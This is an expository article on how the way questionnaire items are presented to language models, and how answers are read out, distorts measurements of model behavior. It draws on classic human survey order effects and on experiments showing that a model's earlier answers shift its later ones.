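# How Item Presentation Format Distorts Behavioral Measurements of Language Models

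## What is measured when a language model answers a set of items

To measure a language model's behavior, researchers give it a set of test items and infer from its answers what it tends to do. (A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.) Researchers have used this method to give models personality scores, place them on political scales, describe their willingness to take risks and estimate how readily they agree with a user who is wrong. Many of the questionnaires come from psychology and survey research and were written for people.

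A language model's scores on a set of items depend partly on how the items are presented. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a case in which GPT models seemed to hold human-like preferences about whose life to save in a moral dilemma. When a second team relabeled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. People also answer differently when the order or layout of a questionnaire changes, and survey researchers have studied such effects for decades. How far their findings and explanations apply to language models depends on how a model arrives at an answer.

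### How a model produces an answer

A model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature rescales the distribution before the draw. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) explains that values below one concentrate probability on the likeliest tokens, values above one spread it out, and a value of zero always selects the likeliest token. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3, asking the question ten times will yield about seven yeses at temperature one and ten at temperature zero.

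Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, and on its context window, the text available to it at that moment. The context window holds the instructions, any earlier items and the model's answers to them. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) call a model's answers separable if the answer to an item stays the same whichever other items share the prompt and wherever the item stands among them. The architecture of an ordinary language model does not enforce this. When a model answers 25 items in one response, its context window contains all 25 items and its first eleven answers by the time it writes the twelfth. Engineers can enforce separability with attention masks, which stop the computation for one item from using the text of the others, but the masks must also block the answers to the other items, and an item's position number must not depend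 on its place in the list.

A language model's earlier answer can affect its later ones. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) wrote a "Yes" or a "No" into the conversation as though the model had given it, then asked a different question about the same subject. Swapping that one word shifted the second answer, although nothing in the conversation asked the model to be consistent.

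### Items, dispositions and three ways of administering them

An item is one question, statement or scenario that a model or person answers or rates. A set of items is meant to measure a disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way across situations. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, hold that a profile describes a model only to the extent that other items, framings and tasks produce the same profile. If a model comes out calm on one questionnaire and anxious on a reworded version, the two scores are not yet evidence of a disposition.

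The administration format is everything about how items are delivered except their content: their grouping and order, the answer options, and the conversation history they share. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht et al., 2025), an open-source toolkit for giving questionnaires to language models, distinguishes three ways of grouping items. In single-item administration, the researcher asks each item in a fresh context, with no other items or answers visible. In sequential administration, the researcher asks one item per turn in a single conversation, so earlier items and answers stay visible. In battery administration, the researcher puts all the items in one prompt and the model answers them in one response.

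The table shows a two-statement questionnaire in each mode. The model rates each statement from 1 ("does not describe me") to 5 ("describes me exactly").

| Administration | What the researcher sends | What each answer can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Single-item | One request: "Rate from 1 to 5 how well this describes you: I worry about things." A separate request in a new context: "Rate from 1 to 5 how well this describes you: I keep my cool." | First answer: the first statement. Second answer: the second statement. |
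| Sequential | The same two requests, the second following the model's first answer in one conversation. | First answer: the first statement. Second answer: both statements and the first answer. |
| Battery | One request: "Rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes you: (1) I worry about things. (2) I keep my cool." | First answer: both statements. Second answer: both statements and the first answer. |

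By the time a model answers the last item, it has seen all the other items and its own earlier answers, in both sequential and battery administration. In a sequential conversation, the model answers the first item before it sees the second, but in a battery it sees every item before it answers any, so a later item can influence an earlier answer. Xie and Alanwar distinguish two routes for this influence, the text of the other items and the answers already written. Only the text can affect the first answer in a battery, because the model has not yet written any others.

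Researchers often choose a mode based on token use. *QSTN* reports that putting 16 items to a model took 723 input tokens as a battery, 4,288 singly and 8,216 in sequence, where every call resends the growing conversation. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) compares a whole questionnaire in one prompt with one prompt per item. It warns that with the whole questionnaire in one prompt, a model with a small context window may lose part of the prompt, and individual items may get less attention. Asking items singly avoids both risks, but each request still carries an instruction, a scale and an order of options, any of which can change the answer.

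### Reading the answer

Researchers read an answer in one of two ways. In a text readout, they extract the choice from what the model wrote, using a fixed rule or a second model that classifies the reply. In a token-probability readout, they stop at the point where the answer would begin and record how much probability the model gives to each possible answer.

The log-odds are a common summary for yes/no items. Armstrong adds up the probabilities of all tokens that begin a "yes" (capitalized or not, with or without a leading space), does the same for "no", and subtracts the logarithm of the "no" sum from the logarithm of the "yes" sum. If the sums are 0.60 and 0.30, the log-odds are ln(0.60/0.30), about 0.69. If a change of format moves the sums to 0.50 and 0.40, the log-odds fall to 0.22, but the written answer at temperature zero is still "yes". Probabilities can therefore show a shift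 that doesn't appear in the text, unless the model is saturated, with nearly all its probability on one answer.

The two readouts, token probabilities and written text, can disagree. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that researchers began with probabilities because early models followed instructions so poorly that their free text was hard to interpret. Later models, tuned to follow instructions, may open with "Sure" or decline to answer, in which case the first token reveals little about the choice. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the readouts on 414 public-opinion questions. The option with the most probable first token differed from the option in the text 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% of the time for the largest. Some newer models still show a gap. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable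 rating for 95 to 99% of items, while another model, OLMo, did so for as few as 58%. Part of that gap arises because a model writes a number such as 85 token by token, and the most probable first token may not begin the most probable number.

The generated text is better evidence for a claim about what users will see. But when a model reasons before answering, the reasoning becomes part of the context and can affect the answer. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) asked models to predict real shoppers' behavior, such as whether someone would redeem a coupon. They read the probability of "yes" either immediately or after the model had written a short rationale. The immediate reading ranked shoppers more accurately in 12 of 13 comparisons, by 1.5 to 14.5 points of AUC (the chance, in percent, that a shopper who acted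 ranks above one who did not). The largest gaps came from models the team had fine-tuned for such work. With GPT-5.5 the difference was 1.4 points, but the team had to compare numbers the model wrote before or after the rationale, because its interface doesn't expose token probabilities. For general-purpose models, this is weak evidence that reasoning makes answers less accurate, and better evidence that the two procedures measure slightly different things.

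Even a clear "yes" can be scored incorrectly. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) gave eight models moral vignettes in six languages and interpreted each reply first by its opening word, then by its whole sentence. The two interpretations conflicted in 3.3% of replies to a plain question ("Was what Finn did wrong?") and 31.3% of replies to a negative one ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"), because "yes" to a negative question can mean either that the act was wrong or that it wasn't. Repeating the question does not fix this error, which comes from the rule used to convert the word into a score.

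### Four steps in answering, and what a model has of them

The standard account of how people answer questions comes from *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988). In this account, a respondent first works out what the question is about, then retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, forms a judgment from them, and chooses a response. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) judged that the account was still producing useful research. He recommended supplementing it with work on satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer to save effort, and work on the interview as a conversation with social rules.

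A preceding item can affect a person's answer at any of the four steps. People can use it to interpret an unfamiliar question. For example, respondents who had just answered questions about inflation took an obscure banking bill for an anti-inflation measure. At the retrieval step, questions about women's rights make some beliefs about abortion easier to recall than others. At the judgment step, an earlier item can provide a standard of comparison or a norm, such as treating two countries alike.

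Most effects of layout and answer options arise in the last step, which has two parts. The respondent maps the judgment onto the options offered, and the order, labels and endpoints of those options affect this mapping. The respondent may also edit the answer to match earlier answers or to make a good impression. Tourangeau and Rasinski expected the pressure for consistency to grow when related items are grouped in a block, as they are in a grid.

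Some of these steps have plausible counterparts in a model. Surrounding text can clarify an ambiguous question for a model too, and mapping an answer onto the options corresponds to the probabilities of the option tokens, which labels and positions can shift. Retrieval fits less well. People tend to remember the gist of what they have read, whereas a model has the earlier items in its context word for word, although Lin notes that recent text can overshadow older text in a long session. A separate judgment step is hard to locate when the whole answer is a single token.

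Editing is the most doubtful case. A person who edits has one judgment and reports another. Lin describes how training on human ratings can give a model a general lean toward agreeable and socially desirable answers. This lean may shape the answer from the start, in which case the model is not withholding a franker one. A model also does not tire or lose interest by item 200, so if its answers deteriorate in a long battery, satisficing in the human sense is an unlikely cause. When people and models shift in the same direction, that alone is poor evidence that they do so through the same mechanism.

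### Systematic distortion and noise

A format can spoil a measurement in two ways. Systematic distortion pushes answers in a consistent direction and so shifts an average; collecting more answers in the same format leaves it in place. Noise makes individual answers unstable, and averaging over repetitions reduces it. Meyer and colleagues write the answer to an item as a sum that keeps the two apart:

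answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the disposition. The sign k is +1 for statements that express the trait and −1 for statements that express its opposite. The term b is response bias, a pull toward one end of the scale regardless of the statement, and ε is noise. For the two statements in the table, the trait is anxiety and the midpoint is 3. A respondent with θ = 4 and no bias answers 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". A respondent with a neutral θ of 3 and a bias of +1 answers 4 to both. Because the two respondents give the same answer to the first statement, both answers are needed to distinguish them. The midpoint plus half the difference between the first and second answers gives θ, and half their sum minus the midpoint gives b.

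Differences between models' scores can reflect response bias more than the trait being tested, even when each item is presented in a fresh context. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory in this way and attributed 81 to 90% of the variation between models to response bias, compared with 9 to 16% of the variation between people.

An average score can also stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a model answers twelve yes/no items about taking risks. When asked one item at a time, it says yes to items 1 to 6 and no to items 7 to 12, for a score of 50%. When given all twelve as a battery, it switches to no on items 1 and 2 and to yes on items 7 and 8. The score is still 50%, but four of the twelve answers have changed, a flip rate of one third. If the model had instead switched to no on items 1 to 4, the flip rate would have been the same, but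 the score would have dropped to 17%.

Only repeating the battery with the items reshuffled can show whether the four flips are noise or systematic distortion. They are noise if a different four flip each time, and distortion if the same four do, in directions that happen to cancel. Xie and Alanwar give each item a probability p of receiving a yes in a randomly composed batch. The item's answers in two random batches then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.18 when p is 0.9. An item that always gets a yes in a batch and a no when alone has a p of 1, so its answer is completely distorted even though it never varies between batches. Their model also shows that modest influences produce many flips because many items score close to the decision threshold. When the threshold is at the middle of the distribution, a context that contributes 1% of the variance in the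 underlying scores changes 4.5% of the decisions.

Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling randomness and most of the visible instability, but any distortion remains and repeats identically on every run. Foster found an extreme case of distortion at ordinary temperature. He had Gemma 4, with reasoning switched on, choose between two actions in a game whose payoffs favored neither, and he listed each action first in half of the prompts. The model picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, so the pooled results showed each action chosen exactly half the time, as an indifferent player might choose.

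## Question order in human surveys: when an earlier question pulls or pushes the next answer

In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought Bill Clinton, then president, was honest and trustworthy, and whether they thought the same of Al Gore, his vice president. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first, with the same wording. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) gives the results, taken from a 2002 review by David Moore.

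| Question | "Yes" when asked first | "Yes" when asked second | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Clinton honest and trustworthy? | 50% | 57% | +7 points |
| Is Gore honest and trustworthy? | 68% | 60% | −8 points |
| Gore's lead over Clinton | 18 points | 3 points | −15 points |

A question order effect is a change in the answers to an item caused by the items asked before it. In this design, the effect on each question is the percentage of people who say yes when it comes second minus the percentage who say yes when it comes first. That gives +7 for Clinton and −8 for Gore. Their magnitudes sum to 15 points, the amount by which Gore's lead shrank. Each percentage comes from about 500 people, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 3 points. Both effects are more than twice that size, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

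Each respondent answered in only one order, so the poll cannot give a flip rate. At least 7% of people would have answered the Clinton question differently in the other order, but the share may be much higher because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Pollsters cannot ask the same person in both orders without the first round affecting the second. Researchers testing a language model can avoid this problem by using a fresh context for each order, and can then count the flips directly.

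*Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) explains that later mathematical work on this poll's data leaves out respondents who said "don't know", so the proportions in that work differ from Moore's percentages.

The Clinton–Gore result is a case of assimilation, in which an answer moves toward the content or evaluation of an earlier item. Clinton gained from following the better-regarded Gore, and Gore lost from following Clinton. In a contrast effect, the answer moves away from the earlier item. *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* (2017) cites a poll from the same review about the Republican politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole. Gingrich got 41% and Dole 60% when each came first. When each came second, Gingrich lost 8 points and Dole gained 4, which widened the gap from 19 points to 31.

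In two other polls from the review, both answers moved in the same direction. In one, they rose by 12 and 10 points. In the other, about the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, both fell by 12 points. The gap between Rose and Jackson did not change even though both answers did, so the effect on each question is a safer summary than the gap between them. Wang and Busemeyer account for all four patterns with a single mathematical model borrowed from quantum physics, and derive from it an exact numerical test called the QQ equality.

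### What comes to mind, and where the respondent puts it

The psychologists Schwarz and Bless (1991), in *Constructing reality and its alternatives*, proposed the inclusion/exclusion model to explain why one earlier question pulls an answer closer and another pushes it away. To evaluate something, they argue, a person needs a mental picture of the target (whatever the question is about) and a standard to compare it with. People build both from whatever comes to mind most easily at that moment, not from everything they know. Some information comes to mind in any context. For example, a German voter in 1990 who thought of the Christian Democratic Party would probably have thought of Helmut Kohl, the chancellor. Other information comes to mind only because the respondent has just used it to answer a previous question.

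If the respondent includes that extra information in their picture of the target, their evaluation moves toward it, which is called assimilation. Excluding the information can move the evaluation away from it, which is called contrast. Schwarz and Bless take inclusion to be the default and argue that people exclude information only when something about the task or its context prompts them to.

Exclusion can produce contrast in two ways. In subtraction, the respondent's picture of the target loses a good or bad element it would otherwise have included. In comparison, the respondent uses the excluded information to build the standard, so the target looks worse beside a good example or better beside a bad one. The same information cannot be part of both the target and the standard, so comparison always requires exclusion first. The respondent might also use the excluded example to decide what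 the end of the rating scale means. Schwarz and Bless do not try to separate this from a change of standard, since the two are hard to tell apart in data.

A hypothetical example shows how to distinguish subtraction from comparison. Suppose a respondent pictures a party as three politicians, each rated 4 on an 11-point scale, and rates the party by their average, which is 4. Adding an admired politician rated 10 raises the party's rating to 5.5, and removing that politician returns it to 4. If the respondent instead starts with nine politicians rated 4, adding or removing the admired one changes the party's rating by only 0.6. Assimilation and subtraction should therefore both get weaker as the respondent thinks of more things, but a comparison effect should not, because it changes the standard the party is judged against without changing the respondent's picture of the party.

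A changed standard also affects every target the respondent judges by it, including other parties, while subtraction affects only the target that lost the information. Researchers can therefore test for comparison by having people rate a second target that the excluded example never belonged to.

Schwarz and Bless did this with Richard von Weizsäcker, then president of West Germany and one of the country's most respected politicians. He was a longtime Christian Democrat, but his office required him to stay out of party politics, so a question could place him inside the party or outside it. Some participants had to name the party he had belonged to for more than twenty years, and others the office that set him apart from party politics. A control group got no question about him. Participants then rated either Christian Democratic politicians in general or those of the rival Social Democrats,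 from 1 (unfavorable) to 11 (very favorable).

| Question about von Weizsäcker | Rating of Christian Democrats | Rating of Social Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| His party | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| None | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| His office | 3.4 | 6.2 |

Recalling one fact about a politician raised people's rating of his party, the Christian Democrats, by 1.3 points, while recalling a different fact about him lowered it by 1.8. The Social Democrats' rating hardly moved, and Schwarz and Bless conclude that the Christian Democrats' rating dropped because people left him out when they judged the party. The groups were small, with 19 to 25 people in each condition.

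Under their interpretation, subtraction can lower the rating below the control group's only if some of the control group already had von Weizsäcker in mind. If everyone included him after the party question and everyone excluded him after the office question, the ratings imply that about 58% of the control group (1.8 of a total swing of 3.1) was counting him without any prompt, which is a high share.

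The main evidence for comparison effects is a study of the Barschel affair, a West German political scandal that Schwarz and Bless liken to Watergate. Participants who had just named politicians involved in the scandal rated politicians in general as less trustworthy (3.4, against 5.0 for participants who had not). But they rated three specific politicians with no part in the scandal as more trustworthy (5.6, against 4.9). Subtraction cannot explain that increase, since nobody's impression of those three would have included the culprits. The study had only eight people per condition, so it is better as an illustration of the theory than as proof.

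Schwarz and Bless suggest that an example becomes a standard of comparison only if people have thought about it on the dimension they are about to judge. This would explain why von Weizsäcker did not make the Social Democrats look worse by comparison. A scandal brings trustworthiness to mind, but a question about party membership need not prompt any evaluation. To test the idea, they asked participants a question about either vodka or beer, then had them rate how typically German wine, coffee and milk are, on a scale up to 9. When the question was about how often Germans drink that drink, the three others seemed more German after vodka (5.4) than after beer (4.4). When it was about calories, the ratings were about the same (4.4 and 4.5).

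Time can also separate an example from the target. In an experiment that Schwarz and Bless review, people wrote down three good or three bad events from their lives and then rated their happiness and satisfaction on an 11-point scale. When the events were recent, people who recalled good ones gave higher ratings than people who recalled bad ones (8.9 against 7.1). When the events were from several years earlier, people who recalled good ones gave lower ratings (7.5 against 8.5). A follow-up study asked students to describe something they expected to happen in five years. Describing a good event raised their ratings, but lowered them if the researchers had emphasized that the students would leave university and start work in the meantime. The number of years was the same in both cases, so the direction of the effect depended on whether the students saw the event as part of their current life.

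The theory is less helpful with the Gallup polls. Schwarz and Bless expect that thinking about one person will usually produce contrast in judgments of another, because each person forms a category of one. They expect assimilation only when the respondent uses a wider category that includes both people to judge them. Answers showed assimilation for Clinton and Gore, who belonged to the same administration, but contrast for Gingrich and Dole, who belonged to the same party. The theory can explain either result afterward. To predict the direction, a researcher has to know which category respondents will use, and ordinary surveys don't manipulate that.

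Schwarz and Bless also say that context should hardly matter when a person already has an opinion, because the person can retrieve it from memory instead of constructing one. Gallup's *How Question Order Affects Attitudes on Affirmative Action* offers a similar explanation for an order effect in its annual poll on minority relations. Half of the respondents answered about affirmative action for women first, and half answered about affirmative action for racial minorities first. Gallup thinks many people hold opinions so lightly that a change of context easily changes them.

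### Part-whole questions and the rule against repetition

Survey researchers have paid special attention to pairs of questions in which the topic of one is part of the topic of the other, such as satisfaction with one's relationship and satisfaction with life as a whole. The best-known experiment is by Schwarz, Strack and Mai, in *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences* (working paper 1990, journal article 1991). They had 456 adults answer both questions and varied the order, the presentation and the number of specific questions. Their main measure was the correlation between the two answers, which is 0 if relationship satisfaction does not help predict life satisfaction and 1 if it predicts it perfectly.

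| Order and presentation | Correlation between relationship and life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Life first, then relationship | .32 |
| Relationship first, then life | .67 |
| Relationship first, then life, with a joint lead-in on one page | .18 |
| Three specific questions (job, leisure, relationship), then life | .46 to .48 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that the other accounts for. That share is 10% in the first row, 45% in the second and 3% in the third. A researcher with only the second questionnaire would conclude that a happy relationship is close to half of a happy life, and one with only the third that it barely matters.

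The inclusion/exclusion model predicts the rise from .32 to .67. The relationship question makes the relationship easy to think of, so people include it when they judge their lives. Schwarz and colleagues explain the fall to .18 with the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers in ordinary conversation should not repeat information the listener already has. If a colleague asks how your hotel was and then how your trip was, you will probably answer the second question by talking about everything except the hotel. Similarly, respondents who saw the two survey questions as a pair seem to have read the second as a question about the rest of their lives, and so left the relationship out.

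If the colleague asks about the hotel, the food and the weather, and then how the trip was, you will take the last question as a request for a summary. The experiment fits this reading too. After three specific questions, the correlation was about the same with the joint lead-in (.48) as without it (.46), although the lead-in had made a large difference after a single question. Both correlations were also lower than .67, as expected if the relationship was now only one of several things people had in mind.

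The joint lead-in told respondents that two related questions were coming, and both questions appeared together on one page. Because the experiment changed both the wording and the layout, the fall from .67 to .18 cannot be attributed to the wording alone. Seeing two questions side by side may be enough to make people treat them as a pair. That possibility matters for grids, where every question appears next to others.

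Strack, Martin and Schwarz found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with students, published in 1988, though accounts of it often mix up two sets of correlations. The correlation between happiness with dating and general happiness was .16 with the general question first, .55 with the dating question first, and .26 with the dating question first under a joint lead-in. The correlations between how often the students went on dates and general happiness were −.12, .66 and .15 in the same three conditions. The second set shows larger changes, and writers quote it more often, but the first is the closer parallel to the relationship experiment because it also correlates one feeling of satisfaction with another.

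A low correlation shows that people's relationships had little to do with how they rated their lives, but it is not enough to show contrast. Contrast would also mean that people in happy relationships rate their lives lower than they would have if the general question had come first, and that people in unhappy relationships rate theirs higher. Schwarz and colleagues found such a shift in average ratings in only one subgroup. The evidence that people can leave out what they have already reported is therefore stronger than the evidence that leaving it out shifts their answers in the opposite direction.

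Part-whole effects occur in questions about the economy as well as happiness. *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* describes a telephone experiment with 913 adults in Oregon and 786 in Idaho. Respondents' answers about their state's economy changed when the question followed a similar one about their local economy.

### Do the life-satisfaction results hold up?

In their handbook chapter *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, Schwarz and Strack (1999) argued from experiments like these that people form answers about happiness on the spot, from whatever is easy to think of, rather than reporting a stable inner state, and that this produces pronounced context effects. If they are right, a life-satisfaction score depends heavily on the questionnaire and rather little on the person. The same concern applies to the personality scores of language models.

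The largest direct test of the relationship experiment contradicted the original result. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments across many samples and settings, ran it with more than 7,000 participants. The project compared results using q, the difference between two correlations after each is transformed by z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. For the original study, .67 becomes 0.81 and .32 becomes 0.33, so q is 0.48. According to FORRT's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, an entry in a catalog of replications, Klein and colleagues found a tiny effect in the opposite direction, with a q of −0.07 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to −0.02. Starting from a correlation of .32, a q of −0.07 would mean a fall to about .26, whereas the original study had a rise to .67.

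The original q of 0.48 compares the first two rows of the table above, so this is the comparison that failed to replicate. It doesn't involve the joint lead-in, and FORRT lists no other replication of the study. Thus no large study has tested the experiment's most distinctive finding, that people leave out information they have already given when the questions come as a pair. Most of the support for that finding comes from the gap between .67 and .18. If .67 was a fluke, the appropriate comparison is between .32 and .18, which gives a q of only 0.15.

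Doubts about the effect predate the failed replication. Schimmack and Oishi (2005), in *The Influence of Chronically and Temporarily Accessible Information on Life Satisfaction Judgements*, combined the existing studies of item order and found that preceding questions had a small average effect. Schimmack later returned to the data in a Replication Index blog post, *Thinking Too Fast About Life-Satisfaction Judgments*, and plotted each effect against its study's sampling error. Small studies reported larger effects than large ones (p = .0001), a typical sign that researchers had selectively published striking results. When he extended the trend to a hypothetical study with no sampling error, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant (p = .088). The three results from Strack and Schwarz were outliers even against the inflated trend. Small studies can also show larger effects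 for legitimate reasons, such as stronger manipulations, so the corrected figure is an estimate that depends on the method. However, the large replication also found an effect close to zero.

Schimmack also questions what the experiments can show in principle. In Replication Index's *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"*, he argues that making people recall events from five years ago shows only what they can do when prompted, since few would think of those events in an ordinary survey. People who already have their health or marriage on their minds will think of it without a prompt, which should limit the effect of a preceding question. Schwarz and Strack accept this limit in their chapter, but only after presenting the two studies with the largest effects.

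The two sides also disagree about how stable the answers are. Schwarz and Strack point out that when interviewers ask the same life-satisfaction question twice within an hour, the answers correlate at about .40 and never above .60. Schimmack attributes this instability to the large random error in any single question, and replies that scales with several questions correlate above .80 over a month. His reply is partly persuasive, because if the answers depended mostly on passing thoughts, the average of several answers on one day would not correlate so strongly with the average a month later.

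*The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* tests for order effects under more natural conditions, using a survey that asked about life satisfaction more than once in a single interview and also over periods of up to four years. The questions in between had only small effects on the final answer, and the position of the life-satisfaction question in the interview mattered little.

Question order can change what a general rating reflects more in one population than in another, even when its average effect is small. In *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across Cultures*, Saeki, Oishi and colleagues asked Japanese and American participants to rate particular areas of their lives before or after rating their lives as a whole. In their overall ratings, Americans gave more weight than Japanese participants to the areas going best, especially when they had rated the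 separate areas first. Japanese participants tended to give more weight to the areas going worst.

Whether a language model's order effect counts as "human-sized" depends heavily on which human figure it is compared with. The famous jump from .32 to .67 is a poor benchmark because a model with a shift several times larger than the typical human one could still look unusually stable beside it.

### Order effects that recur across countries

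Other order effects have proved far more durable. Between 2013 and 2015, Stark, Silber and colleagues repeated two classic American experiments with 25,640 people in 12 countries (*Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, 2018). They used 14 probability samples, which are drawn at random from a population so that they represent it.

In a 1948 experiment, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit communist news reporters, but 73% said so when they were first asked whether a communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters. The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness, which makes it hard for people to refuse the other side a right they have just claimed for their own. A 1947 poll found a similar effect for political spending. Support for letting businesses spend money on elections rose from 13% to 24% when the question followed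 one about labor unions, and support for letting unions do so fell from 23% to 16% when the question followed the one about businesses.

If the norm is the cause, the effect should occur only where people favor one side to begin with, because otherwise they have no unevenness to correct. Stark and colleagues checked this by comparing the answers to each question when it came first. In 7 of the 11 samples that got the spending questions, people favored one side. In six of those seven, all but Iceland, support for the less popular side rose significantly when its question came second. In the United States, the shifts were 5 to 6 points in each direction. Denmark and Taiwan are especially informative because businesses were the more popular side there, and unions gained. In the four samples where people favored neither side, the order made no significant difference to either question. These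 results strongly support the explanation, which predicts both which samples should show no effect and which side should gain in the others.

In the second experiment, in 1979, 61% of Americans said that a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. When the question came after one about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby, 48% said so. Support for abortion in the case of a defect was about the same in either order (84% and 83%).

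Researchers have explained this result in two ways, both familiar from the inclusion/exclusion model. In the subtraction account, people assume that the interviewer is not asking the same thing twice, so they take the second question to be about a woman with no medical reason. In the contrast account, wanting no more children seems a weaker reason right after a very strong one. Both accounts hold only if people consider a birth defect the stronger reason. Stark and colleagues found that they did in 11 of 14 samples, and support for the married woman fell in all of those 11 except the Japanese one. The drop ranged from 5.5 points in one American sample, where it fell just short of statistical significance, to 20.8 points in a German one.

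In Denmark, Norway and Sweden, people supported abortion equally for both reasons when each question came first, so neither subtraction nor contrast predicts an order effect there. Yet support for the married woman still fell when her question came second, by 9.9 points in Denmark, 10.7 in Norway and 3.4 in Sweden. Bishop, Oldendick and Tuchfarber had already found evidence against subtraction in 1985, when they asked people for the reasons behind their answers about the married woman and nobody mentioned birth defects. Contrast may still be correct, because a yes/no question doesn't record how compelling people find a reason, and someone who accepts both may think one much stronger than the other. But the Scandinavian result removes the best reason for believing either account. The abortion effect is well established, and nobody has a well-supported explanation of it.

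Individual differences have not explained either effect. Some researchers expected the evenhandedness effect to be stronger among less educated people, reasoning that more educated people would think of fairness at the first question without a reminder. Stark and colleagues found no consistent difference by education in either experiment. The union question had a larger effect on support for business spending in countries with more individualistic cultures (a correlation of .82, based on only eight countries). This goes against the expectation that evenhandedness would matter more in Asian cultures.

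Despite these shifts, the countries would have ranked nearly the same with either question order. Stark and colleagues correlated the countries' percentages when a question came first with their percentages when it came second. The correlations were .97 for the business spending question, .95 for union spending, .91 for the married woman and .99 for the birth defect.

That reassurance applies to the overall ranking and can fail for any two countries with similar levels of support. When the question about the married woman came first, support was nearly equal in the larger German sample (77.7%) and the United Kingdom (76.8%). When it came second, support was 56.9% in Germany and 64.1% in the United Kingdom, so a pollster who had used only this order would have reported a 7-point difference between the two countries.

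## How a model's earlier answers change its later ones

In sequential administration, where a language model's earlier answers stay visible, a researcher can write in either answer to the first question before asking the second. If the model's answer to the second changes, the first answer must be the cause, because nothing else differs between the two conversations. A pollster can reverse two questions and see how the totals change, but cannot choose what people answer to the first one.

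### Changing a single word

Armstrong ran this experiment on 22 models with publicly available weights, the largest more than a hundred times the size of the smallest. The experiment used six yes/no questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. For chess, the questions included whether it is a sport, whether it is a game and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong paired every question with every other question about the same subject, in both orders, which gave 3,600 pairs. In the main instructions, Armstrong told the model to answer as a random adult taking a short opinion survey.

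The measure of the effect is called coupling. It is the difference that the first answer makes to the log-odds of the second:

coupling = log-odds of "yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "yes" after a first "No"

Suppose the second question is whether chess is physically demanding. After a "Yes" to "Is chess a sport?", a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.40 and "no" 0.60, so the log-odds of "yes" are ln(0.40/0.60), or −0.41. After a "No" to the first question, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75, and the log-odds are −1.10. The coupling is −0.41 − (−1.10) = +0.69. A positive coupling means that the first answer makes the same answer to the second question more likely. If the two sets of probabilities were swapped, the coupling would be −0.69, and the first answer would make the same answer less likely.

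Changing a model's first answer changed its probability of answering "yes" to the second question. Ignoring direction, the average change was 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models and 71 points in the other, a very small Qwen3 model. In that model, the second answer shifted toward the first in every pair. In 15 of the 19 models that had been through instruction tuning (training to follow requests and behave as an assistant), the second answer shifted away from the first more often than toward it.

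A push from an earlier answer can be reasonable. For example, it makes sense for a model that has just called a tomato a fruit to be less likely to call it a vegetable. Coupling compares only the words "yes" and "no", and doesn't measure whether the two answers are consistent.

Sensible exclusions cannot explain all the pushes, however. Of the 3,600 pairs, 600 (17%) join two favorable judgments about a social group, such as whether most nurses are honest and whether most nurses are trustworthy. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, only 12% of all pairs showed a pull. Even if all of those pulls fell among the 600 favorable pairs, roughly 30% of these pairs would still have to be pushes. A favorable answer about a group must therefore sometimes have made this model less likely to give another.

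Coupling also doesn't measure any effect an earlier question has regardless of its answer. Armstrong compared a first "Yes" with a first "No" but never with a conversation that had no first question. If both answers raise the chance of a later "yes" by ten percentage points, the coupling is about zero even though asking the first question changed the result.

### The commitment direction

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Armstrong recorded this list at the first answer, once for "Yes" and once for "No", and subtracted the "No" list from the "Yes" list. If each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, the difference is an arrow from the "No" point to the "Yes" point, which Armstrong calls the question's commitment direction.

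Two questions with similar arrows tend to have a more positive coupling. The rank correlation between similarity and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models, on subjects that Armstrong had not used to choose which layer to examine. Correcting for how similar the questions were in wording and in the model's state before answering lowered the range to 0.27–0.68.

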